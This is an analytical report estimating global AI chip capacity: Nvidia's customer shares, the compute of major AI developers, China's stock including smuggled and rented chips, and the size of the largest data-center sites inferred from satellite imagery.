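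Nvidia's statements about its revenue are easy to misread because the company changed which group of customers they cover. For most of 2025 it said that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, since Meta had no cloud business. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia instead said that "hyperscalers", which include Meta, accounted for slightly more than half. The second figure is similar but covers one more large buyer, so the hyperscalers' share had fallen.

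Bloomberg's analysts estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft provided 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta 9.3 percent, Amazon 7.5 percent and Alphabet, Google's parent, 5.6 percent. Omdia's counts of GPUs bought in 2024 have similar proportions, with 485,000 for Microsoft, 196,000 for Amazon and 169,000 for Google. Only 88 percent of Nvidia's total revenue came from data centers, with the rest coming from products such as gaming cards. Epoch AI therefore averages the analysts' figures and divides by 0.88, which gives Microsoft 21 percent of data-center revenue, Meta 11 percent, and Amazon and Google 8 percent each.

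These shares are too low for 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and Google add up to 37 percent, and Oracle probably had less than 8 percent, so the four would fall short of the half that Nvidia reported. Epoch AI therefore raised Amazon and Google to about 9 percent each. It raised Meta to about 13 percent because of its capital spending, which reached $72 billion in 2025. If Meta had stayed at 11 percent of Nvidia's revenue, Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of that budget even though AI was driving the budget's growth. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters through November 2025, roughly half as much as Meta, but it leases its buildings and spends most of the money on equipment, so Epoch AI gives it 7 to 8 percent.

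A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because the largest buyers get discounts. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, they get more chips per dollar than the average buyer by this factor:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10 percent, which is SemiAnalysis' estimate for servers, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

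A share of 7 to 8 percent means that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of 2025. By September about 250,000 H100e, or half that amount, was in place at its campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. That fraction is plausible for the company's largest project, but it would also be plausible if Oracle's share were a few points higher or lower.

### Why the hyperscalers' share varies between sources

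Epoch AI puts the hyperscalers' combined share of Nvidia chips at around 60 percent. Including TPUs and Trainiums raises the share. For all chips, Epoch AI first put it at about two-thirds in its newsletter, then at 71 percent in a later analysis.

The second gap probably comes from an error that Epoch AI (2026) corrected on April 15. Epoch AI had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other", which added about a million H100e to the world total. The hyperscalers' 14.2 million H100e are 68 percent of the original 21 million and 71 percent of the corrected 20 million. The share for early 2024 also rose, from about 60 to 63 percent. Epoch AI does not link the correction to the change in the share. Its April 6 announcement already contains the higher figure, so Epoch AI probably revised that text afterwards.

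### Users

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Google and Meta own millions, but their frontier labs share them with advertising systems, other products and, in Google's case, outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity each of the five largest American developers had for research, training and serving users in December 2025. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

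| Developer | Median H100e, December 2025 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 31 percent of the chips sold by then. But the estimates cover only chips in operation, so it is fairer to compare them with the 12 to 16 million H100e in operation at the time, of which the five developers had 38 to 51 percent. Some of their chips may have been idle, since Epoch AI counts a chip as used if the developer has it available.

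OpenAI's figure leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including them could add up to 25 percent. Anthropic's figure includes the equivalent chips at Amazon, Google and Microsoft because Anthropic pays for them. They make up roughly a tenth of its total. If both figures counted these chips the same way, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic would be somewhat wider than in the table.

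### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.7 million H100e

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published several years of capacity figures, which it gave in electrical power. To convert its 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to H100e, Epoch AI needs to know how much power each type of chip draws and how many of each OpenAI had.

A complete H100 server draws 1,275 watts per GPU. Network switches and other equipment add about 14 percent, for a total of 1,453 watts. A GB200 system needs about 2,090 watts per GPU on the same basis and provides 2.53 H100e. OpenAI rents on long contracts and keeps its older chips, so the mix of Nvidia's past sales implies about 1.48 Hopper GPUs for every Blackwell at the end of 2025. The capacity per watt is then:

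(1.48 × 1.00 + 1 × 2.53) H100e ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 + 1 × 2,090) watts = 945 H100e per megawatt

Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.80 million H100e, from about 660,000 Hoppers and 450,000 Blackwells. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes GB300 systems and some older A100s, gives a median of 1.74 million. GB300 systems draw more power than the GB200 for the same 8-bit speed.

CoreWeave's accounts support Epoch AI's power figure for the H100. In 2024 the company added 197,000 GPUs, almost all of them H100s and H200s, and 290 megawatts of power. That works out at 1,472 watts per GPU, within 2 percent of Epoch AI's figure.

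A larger uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI thinks it meant IT power, the electricity that servers and network equipment can draw. If the figure also covered cooling and other building loads, the estimate would be just over 1 million H100e. The model assigns that reading a 10 percent probability. A longer deployment lag would also lower the estimate, because Nvidia only began selling Blackwells around the end of 2024. OpenAI's additions in 2025 would then contain more Hoppers, which provide less computing power per megawatt.

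A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending on rented chips gives 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimates are 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. OpenAI's capacity therefore grew 3.2-fold during 2025 based on spending and 4.5-fold based on power, which makes its growth less certain than its capacity at the end of the year.

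### The other four developers

The main source for Anthropic is a memo to investors from its rival OpenAI, which estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that about half of that power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide less computing power per watt than Nvidia's Blackwells. This mix averages 865 H100e per megawatt, which leads to the median estimate of 1.19 million H100e. Amazon's two campuses for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, supplied perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 of that total.

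Anthropic's spending suggests a lower number. It paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, 42 percent as much as OpenAI, although the memo implies it had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI. If capacity were proportional to spending, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100e, which is below Epoch AI's interval. Part of the difference could be due to cheaper chips or to rapid growth late in the year, which would raise December capacity more than the annual bill.

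The estimate for Google DeepMind starts from Google's 4.98 million H100e. Epoch AI assumes that 69 percent of these, or 3.42 million, were running. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35 percent of the cloud half, mostly to serve businesses, and that DeepMind used 57 percent of the other half. That comes to 46 percent of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e. The estimate has a wide interval because the 35 percent guess depends on how popular Google's models are with businesses, and the 57 percent guess has even less support.

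The calculation for Meta has the same weakness. Meta had about 1.72 million H100e of its own chips running, and Epoch AI estimates that its frontier laboratory used 52 percent of them, with an interval of 33 to 81 percent. Most of the rest ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Rented chips add about 90,000 H100e to the laboratory's total.

SpaceXAI's total is the most certain because nearly all its chips were at Colossus 1 and 2, for which SpaceX has published chip counts. Even so, Epoch AI's median is 635,000 H100e in its documentation and 615,000 in its announcement. It is unclear whether part of a new cluster at Colossus 2 was running by the end of December.

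The division has changed since then. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. This left SpaceXAI with around 1.1 million of SpaceX's 1.4 million H100e by the middle of the year. Google, although it owns more chips than anyone else, agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs (about 280,000 H100e) from SpaceX starting in October.

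Anthropic is also starting to own chips. It has ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, whose chief executive spoke of 1 gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic in 2026. At about 1,700 watts per chip, 1 gigawatt would power roughly 600,000 TPUv7s, equivalent to 1.4 million H100s. That is more than all the capacity Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

### The American share

Companies headquartered in the United States owned at least 79 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, counting only the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla. The true share is higher because some of the unnamed neoclouds are also American. Among the chips' users, the five developers in the table are all American, but nobody has published a breakdown of the remaining chips by user nationality.

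The share physically in the United States is harder to establish. Epoch AI's ownership data do not record location. Its *AI data centers* database, which it compiles from satellite images and permits, does record location, but it covers only 86 sites, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Those sites may not be typical, because large new campuses are easier to find than chips scattered among older buildings.

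At most an estimated 85 percent of the world stock was in the United States. That is what remains after subtracting about 1.8 million H100e in China and at least another million outside both countries. Nvidia's revenue suggests the second figure, since 15 percent of its 2025 data-center revenue came from "sovereign AI", projects to build up computing power in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore. The actual US share must be lower than 85 percent because the American hyperscalers have many data centers abroad, but it isn't clear by how much.

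### China's stock

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate counts Huawei's chips and legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD. ChinaTalk's count also includes smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese designers and capacity rented abroad.

| Source | ChinaTalk's median (H100e) | ChinaTalk's 90 percent range | Epoch AI's median (H100e) |
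|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | about 400,000 (Nvidia only) |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 660,000 |
| Huawei | 701,000 | 560,000–1.1 million with the next row | |
| Other Chinese designers | 203,000 | | |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The first four rows add up to about 1.8 million H100e inside China, or 9 percent of the world stock. Adding rented capacity brings the total to 2.8 million and the share to 14 percent. With Epoch AI's higher figure for smuggling, the total would be about 3 million.

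ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's numbers for legal purchases and Huawei chips, so the two sources aren't independent on those figures. Nearly half of the legal purchases are H20s. There are about 1.5 million of these, but they count as only 224,000 H100e despite their strong memory. China can therefore run finished models on a considerably larger scale than the H100e total suggests.

Huawei's 701,000 H100e comes from about 1.25 million chips. SemiAnalysis's chip count for 2024 and 2025, which includes 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, is 5 percent higher. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is the largest of the smaller designers, with an estimated 470,000 chips, but they are slow and equal only about 70,000 H100e. These H100e figures assume that Chinese chips reach their advertised speeds, which few outsiders have been able to test.

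### Smuggled chips

The United States banned the export of Nvidia's best chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Half of the method starts from chips that went missing outside China. Court documents and press investigations describe cases involving about 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that total. In the larger, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. The prosecutors identified only $510 million of servers that had definitely reached China, but alleged that most of the rest went there too. In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia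 GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. No one has shown that the company sent the 50,000 unaccounted for to China.

Epoch AI discounts these cases to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived. It then scales them up, assuming that investigators discover between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling, most likely about 25 percent. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e. The detection rate is mostly a guess, informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

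The second estimate starts from the black market inside China. Reporters found dozens of vendors there in 2024, some selling a few chips at a time and others thousands. Multiplying the number of vendors by their likely sales gives 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI combines the two estimates into one with a median of 660,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk's lower estimate is only partly independent of Epoch AI's vendor calculation, because both build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range from 1 to 40 percent. Each of these estimates can change substantially after a single discovery. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

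### Capacity rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. ChinaTalk adds up known and suspected clusters, mostly in Southeast Asia, and multiplies the total to allow for clusters it has not found. The four large American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

During a training run, the chips exchange data mainly with one another, so a cluster in Malaysia can train a model without a fast link to Beijing. The time data takes to travel to and from China is therefore not a convincing reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese developers could use this capacity for large training runs. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Chinese companies have developed sophisticated operations for training overseas.

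A companion article from ChinaTalk reached the same 2.8 million H100e by estimating that the work China's AI systems do needs about 558,000 H100e, and assuming that only 20 percent of the total stock is busy at any time. Assuming 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and 30 percent would give 1.9 million, so the close match between the two articles is weak evidence for the 2.8 million figure.

An official Chinese figure offers a more independent check on the estimate of 1.8 million H100e inside China. A reader of ChinaTalk's first article pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

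China's capacity grew in 2026, though probably no faster than the world's. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress put Chinese capacity at 4.6 million H100e in 2026, including about 1 million rented abroad. That is 11 percent of the 42 million H100e sold worldwide by September.

New American rules could soon reduce the computing capacity that Chinese customers rent remotely. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, the government barred advanced American chips from foreign data centers that serve these customers. The chips would stay where they are, and their owners could rent them to other customers.

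### H200 sales in 2026

In January 2026 the United States began licensing exports of the H200 to China. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress, 2026) estimated that the licensing rule could allow up to a million chips. Far fewer have entered mainland China, mainly because Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and approves each import separately.

ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the first significant deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By November several other large internet companies had received similar numbers. Nvidia's revenue suggests a somewhat larger quantity than these reported deliveries. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25, enough for about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each, though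 that revenue is not from H200s alone, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped these shipments and has not said why.

Around 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong in November awaiting Beijing's permission, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which cites Reuters. At $25,000 each they would cost $15 billion, so Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of them. Few could run in Hong Kong, because a server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so all 600,000 would need 750 megawatts, and the city's data centers have a total capacity of about 581 megawatts. If Beijing let them in, they would add a third to the 1.8 million H100e that China had at the end of 2025.

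### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's own chips are easier to locate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest in China. Huawei began clearing the land in October 2023 and had one building running by June 2025, with 19,000 H100e. A second opened in May 2026 and a third in August, bringing the site to 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power.

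Epoch AI bases the estimate on satellite images. It counts and measures the cooling equipment on each building, calculates how much heat the equipment can remove, and infers the power of the servers inside. It then converts that power to a number of chips using Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the result as about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. The campus's cooling capacity, including a fourth building not yet running, is 286 megawatts, which is consistent with its 304-megawatt electrical substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators.

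Horinger provides about 480 H100e per megawatt, half of what Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's mixed fleet and 40 percent of what a GB200 system delivers. China can compensate for inefficient chips with more electricity, but it can't make enough of them. Epoch AI attributes the shortage to a lack of high-bandwidth memory, of which Nvidia has 73 times as much usable supply as Huawei in 2026.

Huawei also has to divide its output among many customers. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* describes a leaked transcript in which the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek tells investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000. He also says Huawei could make about 750,000 chips in 2026 for the whole country. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

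Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 H100e in December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center.

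## How much capacity stands at one site

At the end of November 2026, the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knew of was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.48 million H100e. The next four sites had between 0.77 and 1.02 million each. In September, Colossus 2 had 1.1 million H100e, which was only 3 to 4 percent of the capacity then running worldwide.

### Sites and clusters

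Epoch AI defines a data center, or site, as one or more nearby buildings that contain AI chips and share a hardware owner or an operator. It sets no firm limit on distance, but as a rule of thumb the buildings are less than 10 kilometers apart. They need not be networked together. A cluster is a group of chips that share one fast network, which lets them work on the same training run.

The largest site may therefore not contain the largest cluster. In 2025 SemiAnalysis called Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, the largest single cluster in full operation, leaving aside Google, which trains across several data centers. The passage, reproduced in OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*, gives Colossus 1 roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s. That equals 276,000 H100e, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. But according to Epoch AI, Amazon's campus for Anthropic at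 New Carlisle, Indiana, had already reached 300,000 H100e in June 2025. SemiAnalysis may not have counted New Carlisle as one cluster, or may have thought it was not yet fully running.

Company project names also make it harder to tell how much capacity stands at one site, because one name can cover several sites. New Carlisle is part of Amazon's Project Rainier, which spans three states (Albergotti 2025, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*). Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* describes Colossus as one facility with three buildings and about 1 gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI lists Colossus as two sites, which had 340 and 946 megawatts in September, or almost 1.3 gigawatts together.

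A site can also have several users. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2. OpenAI is the only listed user of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which has 1.02 million H100e and may be the largest site that serves a single developer.

### From cooling equipment to chips

Satellites can't see chips, but the electricity that servers use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outside the building or on the roof. Epoch AI looks for this cooling equipment along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. As at Horinger, it then infers the IT power from the cooling equipment. It estimates each unit's capacity from its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products:

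IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model puts their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts of cooling under standard conversions.

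Epoch AI converts the IT power to chips and H100e much as it did for OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. It rarely knows which chips a building contains, so it usually infers them from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips.

Abilene is one of the better-documented sites. Epoch AI has six sources for its power, including direct reports of capacity and estimates from cooling equipment and chips. The resulting figures for total facility power range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 as the most trustworthy and consistent value. Facility power includes cooling and other building loads as well as IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes that it is 1.2 times the IT power at sites run by hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere.

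Dividing 147 megawatts by 1.4 gives 105 megawatts of IT power. A GB200 system needs about 2,090 watts per GPU, so one building can run about 50,000 GPUs, or 127,000 H100e. That is close to the 130,000 H100e Epoch AI recorded in September 2025, when the site had 105 megawatts. By November 2026 the campus had 824 megawatts, equivalent to about eight such buildings. Each building's power would be 29 percent greater if the highest of the six sources were right, and 5 percent smaller if the lowest were.

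### Errors in the method

Product specifications suggest that a cooling system's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice Epoch AI's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Errors have been smaller in practice. The cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. Those comparisons overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted it using some of the same reference data. Epoch AI expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time, which means roughly 700 to 1,400 megawatts for a site listed at 1,000.

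The range can be wider for a single site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author also worked on Epoch AI's database, reports that estimates for Colossus 1 ran from about 200 to 500 megawatts. The published capacity was 300 megawatts.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, its model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside, though each can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

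Even an accurate power estimate leaves the type of chip uncertain. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, partly because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has and of what type. A November 2026 revision in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* supports their point. Epoch AI changed the mix of chips it assumed for Huawei's site in Wuhu, adding about 84,000 H20s and removing most of the Ascend 910Cs. The site's estimated power fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts, but its estimated computing power fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e.

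Images are more reliable for following construction. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations. But once a building is finished, little changes on the outside, so analysts often have to guess when its chips started running.

### The record since 2024

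The table lists each new record for computing power at a single site since Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100e. The rows marked "operating" are Epoch AI's estimates of capacity already in use.

| Date | Site | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | Operating |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | Operating |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 | Operating |
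| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 | Operating |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 471,000 | Operating |
| February 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 490,000 | Operating |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 686,000 | Operating |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | Operating |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | Operating |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | Operating |
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1,824,000 | Projected |
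| October 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | 2,000,000 | Projected |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 2,251,000 | Projected |
| January 2028 | Hyperion (Meta) | 3,700,000 | Projected |

Some of these changes of leader are uncertain because the gap between the sites is small compared with the possible error in the estimates. In February 2026 Prometheus was only 4 percent ahead of New Carlisle, and Epoch AI expects its estimate for a record holder to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true capacity 80 percent of the time.

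Prometheus also shows that a record-holding site can grow out of an older data center. It began as a conventional data center in Ohio in 2017, and Meta converted it to AI use in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Its capacity rose from 92,000 H100e in October 2025 to 760,000 in May 2026.

In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the record had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months. The fit has only ten data points, each uncertain in both size and date. Epoch AI varied the data at random a thousand times to reflect this uncertainty, and most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

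The capacity of the largest site has grown faster than the world stock. In June 2025 the largest site was New Carlisle, whose 300,000 H100e equaled 2.5 percent of all capacity ever sold. A year later the largest was Colossus 2, with about 3.5 percent of a world total that was 2.6 times as large as in June 2025.

### Why power grew more slowly

Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at one site grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, doubling every ten months. It rose from 237 megawatts in August 2024 to 946 in June 2026.

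Most of the difference comes from the chips. An H100 system provides about 690 H100e per megawatt and a GB200 system about 1,210, so a site with GB200s can have 76 percent more computing power for the same electricity. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100e per megawatt in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had about 1,180 in June 2026.

The starting points also differ. The first power record in Epoch AI's series belongs to Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, which had 237 megawatts but only 80,000 H100e. Three weeks later, Colossus 1 overtook it in computing power with just 139 megawatts. From Colossus 1 to Colossus 2, power grew by a factor of 6.8 and computing power by a factor of 11 in 21 months. That is a doubling of power about every eight months, faster than the published trend.

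### New Carlisle and Colossus 2

The site with the most electrical capacity may not have the most computing power. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked New Carlisle first with about 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 second with 946. But New Carlisle had 818,000 H100e, 26 percent less than Colossus 2. Amazon equips New Carlisle with Trainium2 chips, which provide about 790 H100e per megawatt there, two-thirds as much as the Blackwell chips at Colossus 2.

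New Carlisle's lead in power depended on buildings 17 and 18, which nobody outside had confirmed were running. Without them, the site would have had 910 megawatts and stayed behind Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the latest satellite image to June 2026, when workers were still installing equipment around both buildings. Epoch AI assumed that the buildings would open five months after their roofs were complete, then added four months for the unfinished work, which gave an estimated opening date in October.

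The campus has no external cooling that Epoch AI could measure, so Epoch AI based its figures on permits, construction progress and the efficiency of Amazon's chips. One public statement supports these figures. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That many chips would equal about 330,000 H100e, 10 percent more than Epoch AI's estimate for that month.

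The evidence for Colossus 2 is better because SpaceX disclosed chip counts in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses them as follows:

| Group of chips | GPUs | Server power |
|---|---|---|
| First cluster, GB200 | 110,000 | 210 MW |
| Second cluster, GB300 | 110,000 | 220 MW |
| Expansion, GB300 | at least 220,000 | over 400 MW |
| Total | 440,000 | 830 MW |

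At 2.53 H100e each, 440,000 GPUs equal 1.11 million H100e. Their power comes to 946 megawatts, including the usual 14 percent added for network and other equipment. That figure may be slightly low, because the filing gives only a minimum for the expansion. If the expansion's GB300s need as much power per chip as those in the second cluster, the total is about 990 megawatts.

Epoch AI checked the result against the site's cooling, which could support about 850 megawatts of IT power, and its power supply, which could support about 900. Both are a little less than the chips would need at full load. The June 2026 date is also uncertain. In *xAI's Colossus 2* (2025), SemiAnalysis counted about 900 megawatts of gas turbines on order beyond those at Colossus 1, but the supplier did not expect the whole order to be operating until the second quarter of 2027. SpaceXAI may have found other power sooner,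 or some of the chips may have started later.

By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, which put it first in power as well.

### How well the forecasts have held up

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast when five sites would reach 1 gigawatt of total facility power. Epoch AI's later estimates of IT power, converted to facility power with its usual ratios of 1.2 and 1.4, provide a check on those dates.

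| Site | Forecast | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | not by the end of November |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | not by the end of November |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 |

The three sites that reached 1 gigawatt of facility power did so two to four months later than forecast. Prometheus had 676 megawatts of IT power at the end of November, which is less than 1 gigawatt of facility power even at the higher ratio of facility to IT power. The forecast for the largest site's size was much more accurate. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and the site had 1.48 million by the end of November.

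Company announcements can be harder to interpret. Amazon's New Carlisle campus became "fully operational" in October 2025, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025), but Epoch AI estimates that the campus had 398 megawatts of IT power that month, a fifth of the 1,925 megawatts it expects by 2028. Amazon plans for the campus to draw 2.2 gigawatts in total, close to the figure of about 2.3 implied by Epoch AI's projected IT power.

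The projections for 2027 and 2028 are less certain. In October 2026 Epoch AI cut its projection for QTS Cedar Rapids from 3.67 to 2.25 million H100e after assuming that B300s would replace some of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. The Goodnight and Hyperion figures date from June and could change in the same way. If the projected dates hold, the record for capacity at one site will grow by only about a third between November 2026 and October 2027, well below the trend. Hyperion would then bring growth closer to the earlier pace.

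An unexpected site much larger than these is unlikely before 2028. Among the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, so most sites that could set a record by 2028 should already be under construction and visible to satellites.

### How much of the world's capacity the database covers

When the database launched in November 2025, it covered 13 sites and about 15 percent of the computing power that chip designers had delivered. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 45 percent of the capacity running worldwide, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. Part of the remaining capacity is at sites below 100 megawatts, many of which fall below Epoch AI's threshold for inclusion.

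Epoch AI calculates coverage by dividing the H100e at the sites it has found by a world total estimated from chip sales. In March 2026, it had found 5.2 million H100e, and chip designers had sold an estimated 20.2 million by the end of 2025, so coverage was 26 percent. If the true total were 16 million, the same sites would cover about a third. The coverage figure can't confirm the sales estimate because it is calculated from that estimate.

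The sites provide a rough minimum for the stock. At the end of November, the database listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI's chips averaged 945 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2025. At that rate, the sites would hold about 15 million H100e. This is well below the 26 to 33 million estimated to be running in September, so the comparison would show that sales were overestimated only if the overestimate were very large. The minimum is also not fully independent of the sales estimates, because Epoch AI often infers the type of chip at a site from its own data on chip sales and ownership.

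Gaps in coverage matter less for the single-site record because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first. Epoch AI still thinks its list of record holders probably lacks at least one entry and that it may have missed a large facility outside the United States.

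## Training one model across several sites

Even the largest site has only a few percent of the world's running capacity, so a run that used much more than that would have to span several sites. Developers could connect the sites with enough dedicated fiber to train almost as if all the chips were in one place. Calculations suggest that fiber could join a couple of dozen very large sites for a small fraction of what the sites cost. Developers could also change the training method so that the sites exchange far less data. Such methods work in experiments, but the largest public run to use one took about a thousandth of the computation of a frontier run.

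### What the chips exchange

Developers divide a training run among chips in three main ways, which they usually combine. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer, one of the model's successive stages of calculation. Each chip produces only part of the result, so the chips must combine their parts before the next calculation starts. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds different layers and passes its output to the group with the next ones. In data parallelism, each group has a copy of the whole model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the model's error.

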